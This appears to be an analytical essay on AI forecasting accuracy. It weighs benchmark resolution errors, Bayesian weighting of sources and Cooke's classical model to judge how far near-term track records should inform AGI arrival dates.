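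The tests also make the opposite error, passing solutions that aren't good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of some of the software reviewed AI solutions that had passed and judged that many were not good enough to add to the project. Epoch AI had thought that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, but in *SWE-bench Verified* it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

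The errors in FrontierMath make a larger difference. The median forecast of 40% looked almost perfect when the question resolved at 40.7%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the main set. Models kept roughly the same ranking, but all their scores rose, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had scored 17% on the old version of the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists its score on the corrected version as 32%, and appears to list 67% on the corrected main set.

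A forecast of 40% is far too low compared with 67%. But rescoring the respondents against the new figure would be unfair, because the same errors also lowered the starting scores they were shown, and they might have forecast more if they had seen higher ones. The original resolution was correct under the survey's rules, but the close match is no longer good evidence that respondents knew how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

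OSWorld's faults affect the size of the forecast error more than its direction, since the median forecast was below both the figure Epoch AI first recorded and the corrected one. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since updated another 10% of the instructions, and 10% of tasks rely on live web data, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven but ranges from 1.54 to 2.03 on five, depending on which five are included, so the difference of 0.03 between forecast and result is too small to interpret.

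Scores that only a developer has reported are another source of error. For example, OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath was about five points higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power per question or a different subset of problems (180 instead of 290). OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so cheating is another possible explanation.

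### Which comparisons a faulty outcome could reverse

When two sources each predict a single number, a correction to the recorded outcome changes which forecast was closer only if it moves the outcome past the midpoint between them. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as cost and compute, the midpoint is the square root of the product of the two forecasts.

| Comparison | The two forecasts | Midpoint | Recorded outcome | Change needed to reverse the ranking |
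|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind and Metaculus, MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% and 74% | 69.05% | 69.6% | Down 0.6 points |
| Hypermind and Metaculus, MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% and about 82% | About 77% | 86.4% | Down about 9 points |
| All AI Digest respondents and those who answered after o3, FrontierMath | 40% and about 50% | About 45% | 40.7% | Up about 4 points |
| Tournament superforecasters and experts, training cost | $35 million and $60 million | $46 million | At least $178 million | Down by a factor of almost 4 |
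| Metaculus professionals and public, 2025 training compute (FLOP) | 2.9 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Down by a factor of 11 |

Metaculus's median forecast on MATH was only slightly closer than Hypermind's, and regrading a few dozen of the test's several thousand answers could have reversed the order. On FrontierMath, the corrections to the problems probably do change which group was closer, in favour of the people who had seen o3. The corrections might also reverse Epoch AI's comparison of respondents by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 were only slightly less accurate than the others across the five benchmarks, and they tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts.

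The comparisons on cost and compute are much more reliable. Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain, but Epoch AI's would have to be wrong by a factor of 11 for the professionals' forecast to be closer than the public's. The public was clearly closer on this question, but one question is weak evidence of who will be closer on the next.

### The differences that survive

The advantage of combined forecasts over individual ones is the best-supported finding. It appeared across the tournament's 38 questions, which covered several subjects. Part of the advantage is mathematically guaranteed, because for any set of questions, the Brier score of the average forecast can't be worse than the average of the individual scores.

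The tournament participants' lead over the educated public is also large enough that a different mix of questions would be unlikely to erase it. It is unclear how much of that lead came from knowledge or skill rather than extra time.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, even allowing for doubts about the outcomes. They gave higher probabilities to all four benchmark results, and their training-cost forecast was closer by a margin too wide for those doubts to matter. This doesn't prove that the experts were more skilled, because the outcomes share causes and come from a few years in which expecting faster progress made forecasts more accurate. Metaculus's lead over Hypermind on MMLU is also too large for any plausible grading error to reverse, but it comes from a single question.

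The other rankings are too weak to use, including those comparing researchers with the Metaculus crowd, the Metaculus crowd with Steinhardt, and AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI early with those who expected it late. The tournament's overall tie is also weak evidence, since 38 questions are too few to rule out a difference of 0.1 in the groups' Brier scores.

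## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to AGI dates

The 2022 tournament's domain experts beat its superforecasters on AI outcomes two to three years ahead. Anyone who wants to use that record, or another like it, to choose between AGI dates has to accept four premises:

- The source did well on near-term questions because of skill, and not because of luck or a general optimism that suited the period.
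- The skill persists when the lead time grows from a year or two to a decade or more.
- Dating AGI takes the same skill as predicting a benchmark score or a company's revenue.
- The people who gave the AGI date are the people who earned the record.

Even a well-measured near-term error is hard to extend to AGI dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups, and his own, with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

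Even if that rule is exactly right, the near-term record is consistent with delays that multiply the lead time by up to three and with delays that add at most a year, however long the lead time is. If a leader says AGI is two to three years away, it would be two to nine years away in the first case and two to four in the second.

Near-term forecasts and AGI forecasts also often come from different people. Few of AI Impacts' 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, and at most 100 people forecast any one question in Metaculus's AI tournament, compared with about 1,900 on its main AGI question. In LEAP and among individual company leaders, the same people make both kinds of forecast.

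### Current dates and what they refer to

The table gives each source's latest date and the dates it gave before. The AI Impacts dates come from Portfolio and Grace and colleagues.

| Source | What has to exist | Latest date | When given | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, HLMI | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | December 2024 | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
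| AI Impacts respondents, full automation | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | December 2024 | About 2138 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| LEAP experts | AI that beats top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 | April–May 2026 | First asked in summer 2025 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047 | April–May 2026 | First asked in summer 2025 |
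| Metaculus crowd, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 | 2028 (October 2022) |
| Metaculus crowd, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder set, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 | Once about 50 years away |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | 5–10 years away (December 2025), about 2030 (May 2026) |
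| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 or early 2028 | January 2025 | None listed |

The survey, panel and Metaculus dates are medians or 50% points, while the company leaders gave date ranges without probabilities. The LEAP dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' 50% date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), and their 50% date without the assumption would be later. AI Impacts' HLMI question makes a weaker assumption, that science continues without major disruption.

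The LEAP definition comes from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post on whether a forecast of AGI in 2027 can be graded. The investor Nathan Benaich published that forecast on 8 October 2026 as the last of nine predictions in his annual State of AI Report. He grades his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But as Lee points out, Benaich didn't define AGI, so his own grading won't settle whether this forecast comes true.

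The AGI dates forecast by LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, so knowing which group is better at AGI forecasting would barely change a reader's estimate. Both groups' dates differ from Hassabis's by about two decades, and no near-term record directly compares either group with him.

### What two null results exclude

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge which participants in its 2022 tournament to believe about the long run. It compared their scores on resolved questions with their estimates of several risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

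If the correlation was calculated from all 169 participants, a measured value of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.15, which rules out a strong link between these scores and these estimates. Skill itself could still be moderately correlated with the estimates, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. If lasting differences in skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and the estimates would appear as 0.15.

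The correlation also shows only whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates, not whether their estimates were closer to the truth. Suppose the accurate forecasters all put some risk between 2% and 4%, everyone else ranges from 0.1% to 30%, and both groups have a median of 3%. The correlation could be zero even if 3% is right and the accurate forecasters' estimates are typically much closer to it. The result also doesn't directly test AGI dates, because the estimates concern catastrophes, and someone can expect AGI in 2030 and consider it safe.

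The result does show that picking the most accurate participants wouldn't have helped a reader choose between high and low risk estimates. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, though the two groups had scored about equally well overall.

The AI Digest survey offers more direct evidence about AGI dates, because Epoch AI could split respondents by when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who expected it after 2030 had slightly better benchmark scores than the rest, with a mean of +0.059 against −0.014 and a median of +0.088 against +0.023. The p-value of 0.39 implies a 95% interval for the difference in means of about −0.09 to 0.24. Since individual scores spanned about eight points, this interval excludes a large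 average advantage for either group on these benchmarks.

The test provides little evidence about people with much later dates, because few took part. About four fifths of the "later" group expected HLMI between 2031 and 2040, so the test mostly compared people who expected HLMI within five years with people who expected it within 15. Neither group's HLMI date has been scored, and either group could still be right about it despite the tie on benchmarks.

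Forecasters with strong general records have also disagreed widely about when AGI will arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The questions differ, and Samotsvety answered after ChatGPT's release, so wording and news may explain some of the gap. Even so, it is hard to see how general forecasting skill could be a reason to trust both numbers.

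### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

Superforecasters earned their name in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019). An AGI date of 2047 is about 21 years away, more than 40 times as far as six months.

Muehlhauser, working for Open Philanthropy, searched for older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and that he could grade. He concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would produce "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a program that does well only on IQ tests. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, had weak incentives to be accurate, and seldom competed with each other or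 with a simple baseline.

Experts' accuracy did fall in Tetlock's earlier research, but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed. People often exaggerate it by citing the research as showing that accuracy falls towards chance within five years.

The best direct evidence came later, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, where Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In both years, forecasters judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also judged which countries' borders would change and which countries would lose territory to secession.

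Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in borders and secession had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew with lead time on both subjects, by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on proliferation.

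Knowledge of a subject can still be useful for forecasting 25 years ahead, but only in some subjects. Averaging forecasts also helped most at 25 years, which is encouraging for anyone relying on a panel's median.

The study can't support much more than that. It had 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

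They also found that people who gave a country at least a 10% chance of change in the first five years usually didn't raise it enough for longer periods. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 41% over 25, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. A forecaster can therefore be right about the near future and wrong about the distant one through a mistake in arithmetic alone.

AGI resembles nuclear proliferation in some ways, since specialists can watch the companies trying to build it. But proliferation involves many countries and has several past cases, while AGI has none. The 1997 forecasters also answered a similar question, about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

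| Period starting in 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better Brier score so far, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a single nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73. The two groups also gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years ahead, so knowing which was more accurate doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about 2047 or 2097.

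### Right about benchmarks, wrong about AGI

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to predict how fast AI will improve on tests and judge what level of performance on those tests would amount to AGI. Benchmark questions test only how well forecasters predict the rate of improvement.

Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI, which Epoch AI quotes without defining the term, was about 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so both could predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

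The design of the tests gives Erdil's argument some support. RE-Bench's problems, for example, give quick feedback and involve few parallel tasks. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, and Epoch AI says that a good RE-Bench score doesn't imply that AI can automate that research. Lifland's argument would gain support if systems keep mastering longer and more varied tasks, because that would leave fewer abilities that the tests might be missing.

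The size of the disagreement shows what kind it must be. Take METR's 80% time horizon, which was about 3.1 hours in May 2026, and suppose two people agree that it will double every four months. One thinks AGI requires a horizon of a working month (about 167 hours), and the other thinks it requires ten working years (20,000 hours). The wait in months is

$$4 \times \log_2\frac{167}{3.1} = 23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4 \times \log_2\frac{20{,}000}{3.1} = 51.$$

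The first person expects AGI in spring 2028. The second, who requires a time horizon 120 times as long, expects it only 28 months later, in summer 2030. A different threshold alone can't explain a gap of decades, so someone with a much later date must expect the trend to slow sharply or think that AGI needs abilities the time horizon doesn't measure. Several more years of accurate time-horizon forecasts would test whether the trend is slowing, but not whether AGI needs those other abilities.

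Thresholds also change, even among people who use this method. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The change may have been right, but no one could have confirmed that from a benchmark score.

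### What revisions reveal

Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and expects to say 30% next year if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Those forecasts are consistent only if fast and slow progress are equally likely. If the person thinks fast progress has an 80% chance, next year's forecast will average 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, and they should say 26% now.

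A single revision may be a correct response to news, so it isn't evidence of bias. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters keep making the same mistake. For AGI, a run of revisions to earlier dates is especially strong evidence of this, because an uneventful year should usually push the date later. For example, someone who sees a constant 7% chance of AGI each year always has a median about ten years away, so their median date moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI.

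AI Impacts' HLMI date moved earlier in each of the three surveys after 2016. That alone is weak evidence that respondents' dates tend to be too late, because it would happen one time in eight if earlier and later moves were equally likely, and the first move, between 2016 and 2022, was only a year. But the next two moves were 13 and five years, and the milestones that came due after the 2022 survey also arrived earlier than its respondents had forecast. Together, these make a bias towards late dates likely.

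Some of the shift could come from a change in who answered, though Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from widening the 2023 survey from two venues to six. The shift also doesn't depend on one wording of the question. In 2023, even respondents given the wording that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. The forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier twice, so the surveys don't show a steady trend on every definition.

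Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier AGI dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods. But researchers, crowds and modellers all reacted to the same products, including ChatGPT, so their revisions aren't very independent. The shift is better evidence that the old dates were too late than that the new ones are right.

Some forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI was 2028 in October 2022 and 2028 again in July 2026. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, their rough median for AI that matches the best programmers was 2028. Kokotajlo's date for the similar software-engineer milestone was late 2029 around the start of 2026 and mid-2028 by April. Their record gives no sign of a consistent bias toward early or late dates, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

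Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away and in October 2026 that it was two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He described himself as "updating nearer and nearer". If he expects his estimate to keep moving closer, he should already be giving an earlier date.

There are reasons to interpret Hassabis's remarks cautiously. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so a change in his wording may not reflect a new forecast.

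### The 2030 questions

The next large test will come in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. Participants will then have scores at lead times of two or three years and of about eight, so the Forecasting Research Institute can check whether those who did well at the shorter one also did well at the longer. It also plans to examine whether the best medium-range forecasters hold different views about long-term risks. Several of the questions concern AI's effects beyond test results, such as the share of US output from software and information services and the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force.

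Only one of these questions is directly about whether AGI exists, and it depends on whether Bostrom affirms that it does. If he does, the superforecasters' 1% will get a Brier score of 0.98 and the domain experts' 9% will get 0.83. Someone who started out undecided between the two forecasts would then favour the experts' by 90% to 10%, because it gave the outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.008, and the same person would favour the superforecasters' forecast by 52% to 48%, because it gave the outcome only 1.09 times as much probability.

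A "no" would therefore give almost no evidence about which group to trust, even though both groups thought it by far the more likely result. A "yes" would mainly show what Bostrom counts as AGI. He could accept a system that falls well short of LEAP's definition, which requires AI to beat top professionals at most non-physical work and sets a limit on its cost.

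## How far a track record should change a source's weight

The 90% to 10% split in the experts' favour, if Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, comes from Bayes' rule, which turns a record into weights. A reader gives each source a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the source gave to what happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For experts (E) and superforecasters (S), this means

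$$\frac{\text{new weight}_E}{\text{new weight}_S} = \frac{\text{old weight}_E}{\text{old weight}_S} \times \frac{p_E}{p_S}.$$

The last fraction is called the Bayes factor. If the starting weights are equal, it is the experts' final weight divided by the other source's.

### What the tournament's benchmark results imply

If the 2022 tournament's four AI benchmark results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favor. If the results were effectively one event observed four times, a better Bayes factor would be the typical ratio for a single result, which is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8.

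Both numbers depend on assumptions about how correlated the four results are, which nobody has measured. The 65 assumes that the results are independent, which nobody believes, and the 2.8 assumes that an Olympiad medal adds no evidence beyond a reading test. A correlation of 0.5 would make the four results worth 1.6 independent ones and give a factor of 5.3. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses, that the experts' probabilities were right and that the superforecasters' were. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, so a third forecaster might deserve more weight than either.

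Choosing these four questions also favours the experts. Over all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate. Small differences on many questions can cancel a few large ones. If superforecasters had given 90% to the correct answer on each of the other 34 questions and experts had given 80%, the Bayes factor for those questions would be (0.9 ÷ 0.8)³⁴, or about 55 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. That would reduce the experts' advantage from 65 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. These probabilities are invented to show how a tie is possible, and the institute's summary gives accuracy scores for the full set, not a Bayes factor.

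Someone interested only in AI could reasonably set aside the questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen. The remaining evidence would be more relevant, but there would be far less of it.

### What the weights do to a forecast

Suppose experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and superforecasters give it 15%. The table shows the weighted average of these two forecasts under each treatment of the four results. The last column assumes a one-in-four chance that accuracy on benchmarks carries over to AGI dates at all, and uses equal weights if it doesn't. The one-in-four figure is also invented, because no study has measured it.

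| How the reader counts the four results | Bayes factor | Weight on experts | AGI by 2035 | After the discount for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1 | 50% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| As one observation | 2.8 | 74% | 41% | 35% |
| As 1.6 observations | 5.3 | 84% | 44% | 35% |
| As four observations | 65 | 98% | 49% | 37% |

Whether the evidence is 2.8 to 1 or 65 to 1 is disputed, but choosing one over the other changes the answer by eight percentage points before the discount and two after it. A weighted average can't exceed the higher forecast, so even very strong evidence has a limited effect. The answer depends more on the gap between the two forecasts and on how well the reader thinks past accuracy carries over to new questions.

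The effect can be even smaller with real forecasts. The median AGI dates of LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart, and the experts now give the later date. Giving the experts more weight for having expected faster progress in 2022 would therefore make the combined date later.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have faced the same problem for decades, and some use the classical model, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues. Governments and researchers have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. The analyst asks experts the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

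Experts usually answer each seed question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three numbers create four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score, $C$, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through chance alone. A second score, $I$, measures informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The weight is

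$$w \propto C \times I \quad \text{if } C \ge \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

The analyst chooses the cut-off $\alpha$ that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

For example, suppose two forecasters answer ten seed questions about AI. The first forecaster's four bins contain one, four, four and one of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second tends to underestimate progress, and the bins contain zero, two, six and two, which gives a score of 0.12. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about seven times the weight. If both keep the same proportions over 20 questions, the scores become 0.62 and 0.009, and the first gets 67 times the weight.

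That jump is justified only if the ten extra questions are independent of the others. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three studies whose seed questions covered related regions and periods. In its main estimates, sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Similarly, a forecaster who failed to predict one general advance in AI could get several related questions wrong and lose almost all weight for a single mistake.

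#### Does it beat equal weights?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. But the researchers scored the forecasts with the same formula and on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and grade the combined forecast on the rest. Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one question at a time, and the model did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

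Colson and Cooke (2017) argue in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that testing the model by leaving out one question at a time is biased against it. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. A simplified version of the model weights the two experts equally. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second and raises the combined forecast of heads to 68%. The tester then grades that forecast on the tail that was removed.

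They instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, in 33 studies. The model beat equal weights in 26. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this test to 49 studies, and the model beat equal weights in 42. They also shuffled the answers at random among the experts in each panel. Experts differed much more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts really were better across many questions.

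These wins depend on how the studies define "better". On new questions, the model's average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The model won because its ranges were much narrower. Narrow ranges help an engineer who needs a usable estimate of a leak rate, but they are less useful to someone reading AGI forecasts, where an honest statement of uncertainty may matter more.

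Simulations by Calleo suggest that the cut-off reduces the benefit of weighting. He gave panels of eight artificial experts 20 seed questions and then tested them on new ones. With the optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the weighted forecasts ranged from 6% better than equally weighted ones to 1% worse. Without a cut-off, they were 13% to 19% better.

There is less evidence on questions like those in AI forecasting. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to yes-or-no questions from the IARPA geopolitical tournament. The improvement over equal weights was slight and not statistically significant, even though they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to calculate them.

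The closest test of weighting AI forecasts by past accuracy is the Metaculus Prediction, which beat the site's ordinary crowd forecast on yes-or-no AI questions but not on numerical ones. It also pushed probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so the weighting may not explain all of its advantage.

Weights seem most useful for excluding poor forecasters. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which tested Cooke's method on language models, found that equal averaging is competitive when every model is strong but becomes fragile when unreliable models are added. By that reasoning, the tournament's record justifies giving the educated public much less weight than the participants, but it doesn't justify favoring either experts or superforecasters over the other.

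#### What it would require for AGI dates

Using the model would require the people who give AGI dates to answer the same seed questions at the same time, with ranges instead of single numbers. Company leaders almost never do this. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts give several points on a curve, but each person sees only a few milestones, and most don't answer later surveys.

Having too few questions is also a problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. The 49 studies show that weights from about ten questions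 can be useful, but those questions were less closely linked than AI benchmarks are.

Adding more benchmarks wouldn't solve this. Calleo calculates that if every pair of outcomes has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, seed questions can count as at most about 15 independent ones, however many are asked. At 0.5 the limit is about seven. The seed questions would have to cover subjects such as revenue, electricity use and hiring as well as test scores.

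LEAP comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the same people forecast both near-term outcomes and AGI. Its data could also be used to weight individuals instead of whole groups, which may be more useful. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. Good weights could therefore change the panel's AGI date a great deal, even though the two groups' medians are close. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to find its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics.

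Even then, nobody could check whether the weights improved the AGI forecast. This is also true of the method's other uses. Colson and Cooke explain that analysts rarely observe the quantities they wanted to know, so the tests use held-back seed questions.

### Correcting a bias instead

Weighting sets how much each source's forecast counts, while correcting a bias changes the forecast itself. Only a correction can remove an error that every source shares. If the true chance of AGI by 2035 were 70%, no weighted average of a 50% forecast and a 15% forecast would produce that number.

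One proposal is to move superforecasters' AGI dates earlier because they underestimated benchmark scores. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH and MMLU scores for both June 2022 and June 2023, so their forecasts can be used to test this kind of correction. Their 2022 forecasts were 37.6 points too low on MATH and 10.4 points too low on MMLU. Adding those errors to their 2023 forecasts gives the following:

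| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2023 | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 101.7% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82.9% | 86.4% |

The correction rightly raised both forecasts, which were too low again. It made the MMLU forecast much more accurate but produced an impossible score on MATH. One reason is that the forecasters had seen the first results before making their final forecasts for 2023. They had already raised their expectations on MATH, so the correction adjusted for the same error twice.

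The same objection applies to moving superforecasters' current AGI dates earlier because they used to be too cautious. The benchmark errors date from 2022, and LEAP's superforecasters have seen almost four years of AI progress since then. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the panel's experts do. Adjusting their AGI dates for the old errors would mean assuming that they had learned nothing. There is also no known way to convert an error in benchmark points into a number of years. The superforecasters also overestimated climate technology, which is evidence against treating their caution as a fixed habit.

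A correction is easier to defend for the AI Impacts surveys. Their record suggests that 2042, their most recent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is more likely to be too late than too early. But their past revisions ranged from one to 13 years, so the record doesn't support any particular replacement date.

### Which source has earned extra weight?

#### Surveyed researchers

The best reasons to give weight to AI researchers' forecasts are that they know the technology and that they are invited to the surveys because they published research, not because they enjoy forecasting or worry about AI. No other source reaches as many specialists who wouldn't otherwise publish a forecast. But their knowledge hardly helped them predict which of the 2016 milestones would come first, since giving every task the same 28% chance would have scored almost as well.

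The researcher surveys should be included in any average, but their record on milestones doesn't justify giving them more weight. Critics would give them less because the answers depend so much on how the questions are worded. That is a good reason to distrust the exact year, but the organisers publish both versions, so readers can see how large the problem is, which they can't do with most other sources.

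#### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus can respond to a new model within days, and Steinhardt ranked its crowd first on the June 2023 benchmarks, but its lead over him was tiny and GPT-4 largely decided both results. Comparing forecasts made in the same month also removes much of the advantage of speed. A 2026 crowd forecast should beat a 2024 survey because it is newer, so a reader should give old forecasts less weight rather than permanently give the platform more.

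The evidence against the platform is too limited to justify giving its crowd less than an equal share of the weight. The strongest evidence is that, six months or more before resolution, the crowd did little better on AI questions than answering 50% every time, but that finding is based on at most 21 questions.

#### Superforecasters

Superforecasters are the only one of these sources selected for measured accuracy. As Colson and Cooke point out, choosing them effectively gave zero weight to 98% of the participants in Tetlock's project. The advantage of forecasters selected this way seems to last at least a year. In the same geopolitical tournament, Hanea and colleagues put the previous year's best performers into special groups without telling them, and these groups outscored the others, though not by a statistically significant margin. The argument for giving superforecasters more weight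 is weaker for AI, because those who forecast elections and wars well still made large errors about AI.

Those errors are the main reason to give superforecasters less weight. But one general surprise could explain them, so a reader who wants to penalise superforecasters should use a ratio nearer to 2.8 to 1 than 65 to 1, and discount it heavily for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

#### Lab leaders

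Company leaders see new systems before outsiders do, and their companies control some of the spending and research that will determine when AGI arrives. But Amodei's prediction about code was wrong despite his inside knowledge, even if he meant only Anthropic's code.

In Todd's comparison, lab leaders were only slightly too optimistic, even though they profit from excitement about AI. That motive is the usual argument for ignoring them, but it doesn't show how much they exaggerate. The larger obstacle to weighting their forecasts is that they seldom give probabilities, so applying Bayes' rule requires guessing what they meant.

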